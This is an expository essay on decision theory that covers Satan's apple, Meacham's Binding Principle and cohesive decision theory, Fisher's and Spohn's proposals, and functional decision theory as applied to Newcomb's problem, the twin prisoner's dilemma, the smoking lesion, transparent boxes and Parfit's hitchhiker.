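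The problem is harder when Eve decides about each piece as it comes. If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more, as if she were choosing all at once. If she cannot, she has to consider how each choice will influence the later ones. If she were sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that declining it would lead her to decline them all, she should decline it. But if she is always certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she can treat the later choices as fixed, as in Satan's table, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece.

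An ordinary plan does not help Eve, because nothing prevents her from changing her mind. She may resolve to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers her the next one, taking it is still slightly better than declining it. Even very reliable binding might not be enough. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to the three authors that if Eve had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece against her plan, then over an infinite series of offers the probability that she takes infinitely many pieces would be 1.

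To make their verdict easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. All of them want only what is best for her. Advisor 37 knows that he cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should do the same with their pieces. If he thinks the others reason much as he does, EDT may give him a reason to decline, because his declining would be evidence that they decline too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and do not count this as a reason. When every advisor recommends taking his piece, Eve loses the Garden even though none of them has made a mistake.

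Arntzenius and colleagues reject the suggestion that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice in it is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so a norm that applied only to whole sequences could not motivate anyone to decide differently. They think Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. It was already well known that binding can help people who expect their values to change, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. Eve needs it even though her values stay the same throughout.

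The argument depends largely on comparing Eve to the advisors, and an opponent can reject that comparison. The advisors are strangers who cannot communicate, whereas Eve is one person who remembers what she resolved a minute ago. McClennen, who denied that someone partway through a plan should choose as if she were starting afresh, would not accept that Eve's later selves are like strangers. A later discussion of the puzzle, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, compares Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and from whom a clever trader can extract money indefinitely. Eve can be exploited in a similar way, although her preferences have no obvious defect and she got into trouble through dominance reasoning, which philosophers usually regard as a model of rationality.

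### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence of standard theory into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of decision making if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The 2004 paper does not state the principle explicitly, but its authors confirmed to Meacham that he had understood them correctly.

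The principle needs one restriction. Under one conceivable theory, people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot. This terrible advice affects only people who cannot bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the theory on that ground. Meacham therefore suggests applying the principle only to rules of the standard form, whose recommendations depend solely on the agent's current beliefs, current utilities and available acts.

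Even with this restriction, the principle would excuse a great deal. It changes the force of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, for example, and would protect CDT from an objection based on a story by Gibbard and Harper. A man has to spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death wrote down the city where he will look for the man, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would go. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so CDT favours Damascus. But once he expects to go to Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo.

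Meacham does not think this instability is much of a problem in itself, since the man will end up in one city or the other. He finds a longer version, adapted from Reed Richter, more troubling. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, and decides at every step which way to go. He is tired and thirsty, and if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours, he will die a worse death from jackals. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, then turns round and walks towards the other until the same thing happens. He wastes four hours before the approach of night forces him into the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at once and spend those hours in a tavern. By the Binding Principle, his wandering therefore does not count against CDT.

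### Two senses of binding

Meacham argues that the defence of standard theory works in only one of the two senses in which an agent might be "able to bind herself".

In the first sense, she has extra options. Her possible decisions form a tree, in which each choice leads to another decision or to an outcome. At every decision point, she gains one new act for each comprehensive strategy, which is a rule covering every decision she could face. Choosing that act takes her directly to the outcome she would have reached by following the strategy. When Satan offers the first piece, Eve can take it, decline it, or settle once and for all on taking just the first hundred pieces, which is worth almost 1. The hitchhiker's bank transfer is an option of this sort.

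In the second sense, binding is strength of will. The agent has the same options as anyone else, but she always does what she plans to do. This is closer to what McClennen expected of a resolute chooser.

Strength of will cannot help Eve while she follows standard theory. If she plans to do whatever the theory requires at each step and carries out that plan, she takes every piece and does no better than a weak-willed follower of the same theory. If she instead plans to stop after a hundred pieces and does so, she is no longer following the theory, because it requires her to take piece 101. Arntzenius and colleagues say that followers of standard theory do better if they can bind themselves, and Meacham concludes that by binding they must mean having extra options.

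An agent who has the extra option of binding herself can get the benefits of a plan without having to make the later choices it contains. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes someone who binds herself to take one box as turning her future self into an automaton. She later takes one box without deciding to, because binding herself left no decision to make.

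### The comparison with mixed acts

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle is false, and he argues against it by analogy with an older defence of CDT. The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo would find the decision easier if he could leave it to chance, for example by going to Damascus if a coin lands heads and to Aleppo if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed act. CDT usually becomes stable when mixed acts are available, and some of its defenders think this solves the problem.

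They might claim that people always have mixed acts available, but people often lack a suitable chance device. They might restrict decision theory to agents who have one, but then the theory would not apply to anyone else. Or they might adopt what Meacham calls the Mixed Acts Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents without access to mixed acts.

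Meacham objects that giving the man a coin changes his problem. Originally he had two options and almost no chance of surviving, because Death is an excellent predictor. The coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it will land, which raises his chance of surviving to 50%. Such a coin would be good to have, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks we can overlook a theory's bad advice to people who are not omniscient.

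He says the same about binding. If Eve could bind herself to taking a hundred pieces, she would face a different decision. Standard theory's advice might be good in that situation, but that does not make it any better in the one she is in.

Not everyone finds the comparison damaging. Schwarz has argued that an ideally rational agent would be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the parallel view about binding. If ideal rationality includes the ability to bind oneself, then Eve's trouble shows that she is not ideally rational, and a theory of ideal agents need not cover her case. But Arntzenius and colleagues cannot easily give this reply, because they insist that an agent who lacks this ability is no less rational for it. Eve also still has to decide what to do about the apple with the abilities she has.

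Meacham suggests that the Binding Principle gets some of its appeal from a weaker claim that he accepts. If no decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, then a particular rule is not at fault for failing to avoid it. This applies the maxim that "ought" implies "can". The equivalent claim about mixed acts does not rescue CDT, because EDT avoids the instability without using mixed acts. Similarly, the claim about binding would excuse standard theory only if every other rule also required Eve to take all the pieces. Meacham therefore sets out to construct a rule that does not require this.

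### Cohesive decision theory

His rule tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. To apply it, she first evaluates comprehensive strategies from her original point of view. The "cohesive expected utility" of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. The term iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially assigned to w, and ic(w : CS) is the probability that she initially assigned to w on the supposition that she would follow CS. As with acts, she can interpret the supposition evidentially or causally, so the rule has two versions. Having found the strategy with the highest value, she looks up the act it assigns to the decision she now faces and performs it.

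The hitchhiker's case is straightforward. In the desert, she would have bound herself to pay if she could, so she pays.

For Eve, declining everything has a cohesive expected utility of 0, taking the first ten pieces has one of about 0.999, and taking them all has one of −9. Taking them all is ruled out, but no strategy is best, because the values of strategies of taking finitely many pieces approach 1 without reaching it. For cases like this, Meacham allows any option that comes close enough to the upper limit. If "close enough" means within a thousandth, Eve has to take each of the first nine pieces, since missing even the ninth would lower the value by about 0.002. From the tenth piece on, she may decline. She can therefore take ten pieces, decline the rest and stay in the Garden without having bound herself.

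But as Meacham acknowledges in a note, the rule permits Eve to stop without requiring her to. When Satan offers piece 500, the strategy of taking exactly 500 pieces is also close enough to the limit, so she may take it, and likewise every later piece. She could apparently take them all without breaking the rule at any step. To be safe, she would have to settle on one acceptable strategy and keep to it. Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman can say that she must stop, but only if she has previously planned to. Meacham's more modest result is still enough for his argument, because standard theory requires Eve to ruin herself in the version where her choices do not influence one another, and his rule does not.

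Meacham's rule, like standard theory, specifies which act the agent should perform in the decision she now faces. Unlike those three philosophers, he does not require her to have willpower, plans or foresight, or to have made an earlier commitment, so she could follow the rule even if she had never thought about Satan's apple before.

Under this rule, she can still act on what she has learned. One possible strategy is "take an umbrella if you believe it is going to rain", and if that was the best strategy from her initial point of view, she should take an umbrella once a forecast convinces her that it will rain. The forecast affects which act the strategy picks out, but not how she ranks strategies.

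A defender of the Binding Principle might complain that this rule does not have the standard form, because it refers to initial beliefs and utilities. Meacham offers a second version that avoids the complaint:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ).

Here u is the agent's current utility function and cr(icᵢ) is her current degree of belief that her initial beliefs were icᵢ. The formula therefore uses only her present state of mind, including what she now thinks her initial beliefs were.

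Neither formula would help the advisors in their cubicles. A comprehensive strategy covers everything one person might do, and advisor 37 decides about only one piece. For such cases, Meacham sketches a "global" version, in which a strategy assigns acts to every possible agent and each agent performs her own part in the best strategy. Since different people have different initial beliefs, this version needs a single set of initial probabilities that is right for everybody, and many philosophers doubt that such a set exists.

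Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results. Under its evidential version, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes should take only one, whatever she sees in them. The theory also has a worrying implication for an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. To use invented numbers, suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5, and an evening of drinking −20, and she thinks she is 90% likely to drink if she goes. Going has an ordinary expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, so under standard theory she should stay at home. But under cohesive decision theory she should go, because the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 10 and the strategy of staying at home is worth 5.

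The advice is bad because it assumes that she will follow the whole strategy, when she has good reason to think she will not. A rule that requires no willpower can still recommend the first step of a plan that requires a lot of it. Meacham claims that his theory saves Eve without binding, which is enough to show that "ought implies can" does not excuse the standard theories. He does not claim that his theory is better than them overall.

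### Fisher's disposition-based theory

In his undated manuscript *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher returns to Gauthier's idea that acts are rational when they express a rational disposition. He thinks Gauthier's 1980s formulation had serious problems and develops one he considers easier to defend.

Fisher evaluates the agent's dispositions at what he calls the critical point, the last time before her choice when they would naturally have formed. In Newcomb's problem, he places this before the predictor makes the forecast. A disposition to take one box would then lead the predictor to fill the box, so it is the better one to have, and an agent who takes one box acts rationally. In the smoking lesion problem, a disposition to smoke does not cause the lesion. A theory that judges dispositions by their effects can therefore recommend both taking one box and smoking.

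Meacham's agent uses her initial beliefs to evaluate strategies that cover every decision she could ever face, while Fisher's agent considers a particular kind of situation from a point shortly before it begins. They also defend their theories differently. Meacham says we have reason to accept a version of cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. Fisher thinks that intuitions about cases give us no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better suits the purposes for which people in fact use a notion of rationality.

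### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn came to accept one-boxing without giving up causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he had begun to find the usual excuse for why two-boxers end up poorer, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he keeps the causal theorist's rule for choosing but changes the causal graph to which she applies it.

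The usual graph of Newcomb's problem shows the act, the prediction and the money. Spohn adds the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention and causes the act. He argues that the predictor's success must come from a common cause of the act and the prediction, since neither causes the other. Eells had taken this common cause to be some unknown factor that influences both the agent's state of mind and the prediction, in which case his tickle defence applies and the agent should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the common cause is the decision itself. The agent has already decided when the predictor observes her, and she acts on that decision later.

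If this is right, deciding to take one box causes the million to be there. A causal theorist then gives the two decisions the same values that EDT gives the two acts, so she decides to take one box. Without the decision, Spohn's graph needs an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn attributes this apparent backwards causation to the omitted decision, which is a common cause of both.

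Spohn considers the toxin puzzle an even better case for his view, because the billionaire asks for an early decision. If the agent makes up her mind only when the vial is in front of her, she should decide not to drink. But if she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's result and the drinking, and she should decide to drink because the money is worth a day's illness. Spohn uses "decided" in a strong sense: the agent refuses to reconsider and doesn't even think that she might. The next day, she drinks the toxin without further thought. Kavka would deny that she can get into this state just by deliberating.

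Spohn insists that he has not turned CDT into EDT. In the smoking gene problem, he recommends smoking, as other causal theorists do. He then imagines a case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of tobacco. He says a rational person in that case should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. In Spohn's theory, a correlation between an act and something the agent cares about matters only when her own decision is the common cause of both.

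The obvious objection is that Newcomb's agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, so she cannot have decided earlier. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and may discover this by deliberating. People have settled beliefs they have never considered, such as that no polar bears live in Africa, and often find on reflection that they had already made up their minds. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

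Spohn's graph does not describe the situation of an agent who reflects and finds that she was never committed either way, so it gives her no reason to take one box. Schwarz interprets Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, in case we ever meet the predictor. On that reading, Spohn has shown only that it would be good to be bound already. Meacham's rule applies whether or not the agent has made an earlier commitment, since she only has to work out what she would have bound herself to do.

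The three theories disagree further if the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. She has not yet made any decision that could cause the prediction, so Spohn's argument for one-boxing no longer applies. Fisher's critical point would also come too late, unless he moved it back to a time before she existed. Meacham points out that an agent who followed CDT would take both boxes even if she could bind herself. The causal version of his own rule must therefore recommend the same. The evidential version still recommends taking one box, because following a one-boxing strategy would be good evidence that the predictor foresaw it. But by the same reasoning, it would recommend not smoking if following a smoking strategy were evidence of the lesion.

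## Functional decision theory, 2009 to 2020: the decision as the output of a function

Spohn's argument for one-boxing works only if the agent has already decided when the predictor observes her. Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't need this assumption because it treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function, which isn't tied to any particular time. A predictor could have computed the output before the agent was born, even if she computes it only today, just as two people can do the same sum in different centuries.

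### From Drescher to the *Journal of Philosophy*

The theory developed mainly outside philosophy departments. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, asked how people can make genuine choices if everything in the universe follows fixed laws. His answer relies on subjunctive reasoning, which considers what would happen if a given event occurred. An agent who reasons this way tends to get more of what she wants, even if only one of her options was ever going to happen. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued again that a deterministic universe leaves room for choices.

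Drescher applied this view to the prisoner's dilemma. If defecting is the right choice for you, it is also the right choice for someone in the same position who reasons as you do. You cannot cause the other person to cooperate, but your cooperating may entail that they cooperate too. He also devised the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He did not give a formal rule for working out what an agent's choice entails.

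Wei Dai proposed a new decision theory on the discussion site LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. This algorithm is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S considers what would follow if it returned Y rather than Z on input X. Any other program that runs S on X as a subroutine would also receive Y, as would any program that runs a different subroutine S′ whose outputs always match those of S. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program that runs S in certain places. The agent should choose the output that makes this large program run the way she most prefers. To estimate the logical consequences of each output, she relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine",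 which Dai assumes without saying how it would work.

Dai's program never updates its probabilities on X, so people came to call the proposal updateless decision theory. His first example was "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor asks the agent for $100 after she has lost a coin toss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had meanwhile been working on his own theory, and readers of Dai's post complained that they could not find it in print. He published it in 2010 as *Timeless Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out. The theory represents this output as a node in a causal graph of the kind Pearl uses. Unlike Dai's program, the agent updates on her observations before choosing.

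The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares combines the graphs from Yudkowsky's earlier theory with the treatment of observations from Dai's. Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, they called the theory "functional" because it treats an agent as carrying out a deterministic function that maps her goals and past observations to her acts. An agent who randomises also fits this description if one of her inputs is a random number.

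Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought the theory into the *Journal of Philosophy* with *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to MIRI, the paper grew out of material cut from early drafts of the longer one. It focuses less on how FDT works than on why philosophers should want it, and offers new counterexamples to the standard theories. In one, set in the story of Death and the two cities, causal dominance rules out the best act.

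### Choosing an output

FDT assumes that an agent's deliberation computes a function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and always returns the same act for the same inputs. The output shows up in her own behaviour, in that of her psychological twin if she has one, and in the predictions of anyone who has an accurate model of her. An FDT agent chooses the output that would have the best results in all these places taken together.

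A causal decision theorist imagines her action changing while everything outside its causal influence stays the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the FDT alternative in the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent imagines her deliberation reaching a different conclusion, which also changes everything that depends on that conclusion.

According to a note in the same paper, FDT recommends acts, as CDT and EDT do, and refers to the algorithm only to evaluate those acts. This rules out a reading that the slogan could suggest, in which the agent chooses which algorithm to have, as Gauthier's agents choose whether to become constrained maximizers. She considers what would follow if the algorithm she already uses produced a different output, not how she would fare with a different algorithm.

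Still, FDT leaves little difference between an act and a disposition. If a fixed function returns "pay" when its input is "safe in the city", then anyone computing that function would pay once safe in the city. So if FDT is right that the hitchhiker can think of the output as up to her, then by settling it she also settles what she was disposed to do back in the desert.

Levinstein and Soares make a related point using a case from Andy Egan. A button will kill all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she does not want to die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. A causal decision theorist treats whether she is a psychopath as a fixed feature of the situation. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath may consist in tending to do certain things in certain circumstances. If so, what she would do about the button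 is part of what makes her a psychopath or not. The FDT agent reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she does not press it. They acknowledge that the case can be modelled in other ways, and this argument would not apply if psychopathy affected her behaviour without passing through her deliberation.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a prediction can depend on a later choice by comparing the agent and the predictor to two calculators. Suppose that two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. They agree because both compute the same sum, not because either affects the other.

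Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently.

Two calculators can agree reliably without a common cause. Any two on Earth probably do share a long history of mathematics and engineering, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine two on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Their displays would agree just as reliably, although neither device influenced the other and they had no inventor in common.

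To show how this relation is connected to ordinary causation, they describe a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. What she writes depends causally on the display and also subjunctively on the sum, since she would have written something else if the sum had been different. They therefore regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Correlation alone is not enough. If the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo, you could correctly guess one's colour from the other's. But if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

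The two systems do not have to match perfectly. A cosmic ray might corrupt a calculator's circuits, or a predictor's model of the agent might contain mistakes, but either error would weaken the dependence without eliminating it. Levinstein and Soares also want the dependence to hold between an agent and a predictor who runs only a decent approximation of her. This requires a measure of how similar two algorithms are, and they admit that nobody has a full theory of such a measure.

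Nobody in the dispute denies that physical systems, like the two calculators, can agree reliably without influencing each other. An evidential decision theorist would call this a strong correlation, and a causal decision theorist would point out that pressing the keys on one calculator does nothing to the other. Proponents of FDT add that when such a dependence involves an agent's own decision function, she should treat it the way CDT treats the effects of her act.

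### The two equations

For an agent who has observed x, CDT selects the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

FDT selects the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is one of the acts open to the agent.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expectation.
- x is everything the agent has observed, and Obs is the variable in her model of the world that records it.
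- P is her set of probabilities. Under FDT it includes probabilities for mathematical claims, such as the claim that 6288 + 1048 = 7336.
- G is a graph in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Under CDT the arrows stand for causal influence. Under FDT they stand for logical and mathematical dependence as well.
- do(...) is Pearl's operation of setting a variable, which changes only what lies downstream of it.
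- Act is the variable for the agent's physical act.
- FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the output of the agent's own decision function when it receives P, G and x.

The equations differ in two ways. CDT intervenes on a variable for what the agent's body does, whereas FDT intervenes on one for what her decision function returns. Also, x is outside the intervention in CDT's equation and inside it in FDT's. The position of x makes no difference in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it makes a large difference when the boxes are transparent.

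An agent can calculate her decision from a model that already contains a variable for that decision. This is not circular, because the variable only labels an unknown quantity, and she can reason about it without knowing its value. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

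Constructing the graph is a more serious difficulty. Pearl has a method for discovering causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for the non-causal arrows in FDT's graph. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what would be true if a function's output were different, either. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the arrows by hand for the cases below.

CDT, EDT and FDT agree when the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes. For example, all three recommend the same choice to a student deciding whether to study. They can disagree when someone else's behaviour is correlated with the act but not caused by it.

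### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and a cooperating twin corresponds to a full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

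A follower of CDT reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that, whatever her twin does, she will be $1,000 better off if she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent treats the two choices as a single output. She receives $1,000,000 if that output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect", so she cooperates. A follower of EDT also cooperates, but because cooperating is evidence that her twin has cooperated too.

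Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate. The FDT agent does not follow this rule or cooperate out of kindness. She would defect against a machine built to cooperate no matter what, because the machine's choice does not depend on her decision function and defecting would earn her an extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to larger groups. Suppose that reaching a voting booth costs each of ten people $1,000, and that each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that they all follow CDT, none will vote unless already convinced that the other nine will. Ten FDT agents will realise that they are all reasoning the same way, and will vote.

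They apply the same reasoning to a single person over time. Someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit would take a few dozen visits. A follower of CDT skips today's visit because going would not make her go next week. An FDT agent notices that she will face the same decision next week, with the same considerations. If her decision function returns "skip" now, it will return "skip" then, so she goes.

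This reverses the comparison that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne drew between Eve and a row of advisors in cubicles. They inferred that because one choice does not influence the next, each should be made on its own. According to FDT, the lack of influence does not matter if the choices are outputs of one function on relevantly similar inputs. That condition is a significant limitation for actual people. An agent who is tired today and expects to be rested next week may face a different input then, and strangers voting in the same election may not reason alike at all.

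### Newcomb's problem and the lesion

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision function to both her act and the prediction, which determines whether box B is full. When she sets the output to "one box", her act and the prediction both change, and the chance of a full box becomes 99%. When she sets it to "two boxes", the chance becomes 1%. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as in EDT, which uses the same probabilities. She therefore takes one box, but she calculates these figures by intervening on the output instead of treating her act as evidence of the prediction.

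An FDT agent who can follow this argument will be almost certain that she is going to take one box, and so about 99% certain that box B is full. She still values two-boxing at $11,000, because she does not carry that confidence into the scenario in which she takes both boxes. For her to take both, her decision function would have to return "two boxes", and a predictor who understood the function would then probably have left box B empty. A CDT agent with the same confidence would take both boxes, since she would value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000.

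Yudkowsky and Soares insist that none of this involves backwards causation. The agent accepts that her choice does not cause the earlier prediction, but she thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing without also imagining a change in the calculation that produced it.

The argument depends on how the predictor works, not only on how often it is right. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a population in which 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour. She takes both boxes, because the predictor would have made the same forecast whatever her decision function returned.

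FDT treats the smoking lesion in the same way. Neither the lesion nor the cancer computes anything about the agent's decision, so she draws an arrow from her decision function's output to her act but none to the cancer. Gibbard and Harper's comparison of this problem with Newcomb's problem seems convincing to a follower of CDT because she can use the same graph for both by changing the labels, whereas an FDT agent needs a different graph for each.

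In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky argued that even a causal decision theorist should recognise a difference between the two cases. Given the chance before the predictor makes its forecast, she would eagerly bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer develops, because that would deprive her of a pleasure and do nothing for her health.

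The full calculation for the lesion is more complicated, because the lesion affects what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. An agent who cannot observe her own desires does not know which of two decision functions she is running. Suppose that she has the lesion, although she is unaware of it. Let p be the probability she gives to having it, and let s be the probability she gives to smoking if she turned out to be running the other function. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and the chance of surviving is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it. Then:

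Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + s × $1,000).

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + s × $1,000).

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that the function she is intervening on controls her act and $1,000 is the value of smoking. The choice leaves p unchanged, so she smokes. An agent without the lesion would do the same kind of calculation, find that smoking was worth slightly less than nothing, and refrain. Smoking would therefore be strong evidence of the lesion in a population of FDT agents, and those with the lesion would smoke anyway.

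This model places the lesion's influence outside the function. Levinstein and Soares explain why it must, using a similar case in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot a despot. A lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for given inputs, just as it cannot change the sum of 6288 and 1048. It can change the agent's inputs, the algorithm her brain runs, or whether her body acts on the result. A description of the case that doesn't specify which of these the lesion changes may be complete enough for CDT but not for FDT.

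### Transparent boxes

FDT gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and the twin case, and the same answer as CDT in the smoking case. It differs from both in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into box B before she chooses. The predictor filled box B if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Its predictions are still 99% accurate. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

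Most people think that she should take both boxes. CDT and EDT agree, and in this case their calculations are the same. She knows that the million is there, so taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Schwarz defends this verdict in *On Functional Decision Theory*, while accepting that almost all of those who irrationally take one box leave with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. A predictor can easily foresee that followers of either standard theory would take both, so they usually find box B empty.

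The FDT agent takes one box even though she can see that both are full. She considers two possible outputs of her decision function for the input "both boxes are full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty.

If the output is "one box", the predictor foresees it 99% of the time and fills the box, and the agent takes the million. In the remaining 1% of cases the predictor makes a mistake and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box, and has a chance q of collecting the $1,000 beside it. The expected value is

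0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

If the output is "two boxes", the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time, and the agent gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% of cases she sees an empty box and again has a chance q of collecting $1,000. The expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Whatever q is, the one-box output is worth at least $990,000 and the two-box output at most $11,000, so she takes one box.

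Surprisingly, this calculation includes cases in which box B is empty, although she can see that it is full. Under either standard theory, an agent conditionalizes on what she observes, giving probability zero to every possibility that conflicts with it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The FDT agent does not do this before evaluating her options. She uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing. She intervenes on FDT(P, G, full) because she has seen a full box, and would have intervened on FDT(P, G, empty) if she had seen an empty one. In both cases she evaluates the results across all the possibilities that her model contained at the start.

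In most situations, this has the same effect as ordinary learning from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program has to state the probability that the next ball will be red, and more accurate answers score better. The program's output for the input "one red ball so far" can affect its score only in the cases where the first ball is red. In those cases, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best output is 4/9. This is the number that conditionalizing would have given, but the program reaches it without changing its probabilities.

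The transparent boxes break this match because the agent's output for "full" matters even when the box is empty. Before deciding whether to fill the box, the predictor had to work out what she would do if she saw it full. If she dismissed the empty-box cases as soon as she saw the million, she would ignore most of the consequences of her output.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its followers never expect information to harm them. An evidential decision theorist who knew she was about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If she could not see the million, leaving the $1,000 would still be evidence that the other box held the million, so she would leave it. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold, because she leaves the $1,000 either way. Her opponents can reply that she avoids being harmed by the information only by declining to profit from it, since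 she leaves the extra $1,000 even when she can see a million dollars that nobody will take away.

### The hitchhiker again

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker as one problem. The driver rescues the agent if the driver expects the agent to pay $1,000 in the city, and the predictor fills the box if the predictor expects the agent to give up $1,000 when she sees that it is full. In both cases the agent decides only after she has seen that the prediction was in her favor.

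The numbers bear this out. Assume that the agent would take the $1,000 if she saw an empty box, so that q = 1. Then the outcomes correspond as follows:

| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, does not pay | $0 | Full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | Full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Empty, takes both | $1,000 |

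Each value on the right is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which option is best. The disposition to pay was worth $979,010 more than the disposition to keep the money. With q = 1, the difference between $990,010 and $11,000 is also $979,010.

Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because of how they are presented. The hitchhiker's story emphasizes dying in the desert, while the other emphasizes money left on a table. The hitchhiker who keeps her $1,000 also betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

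If the two problems really are the same, people must give up one of these judgments to be consistent, but they could give up either. Yudkowsky and Soares give up the judgment that the agent should take both boxes. Someone else might keep it and decide that the hitchhiker has only a moral reason to pay. The payoffs leave out gratitude and honesty, which may be what most people have in mind when they say she should hand over the money.

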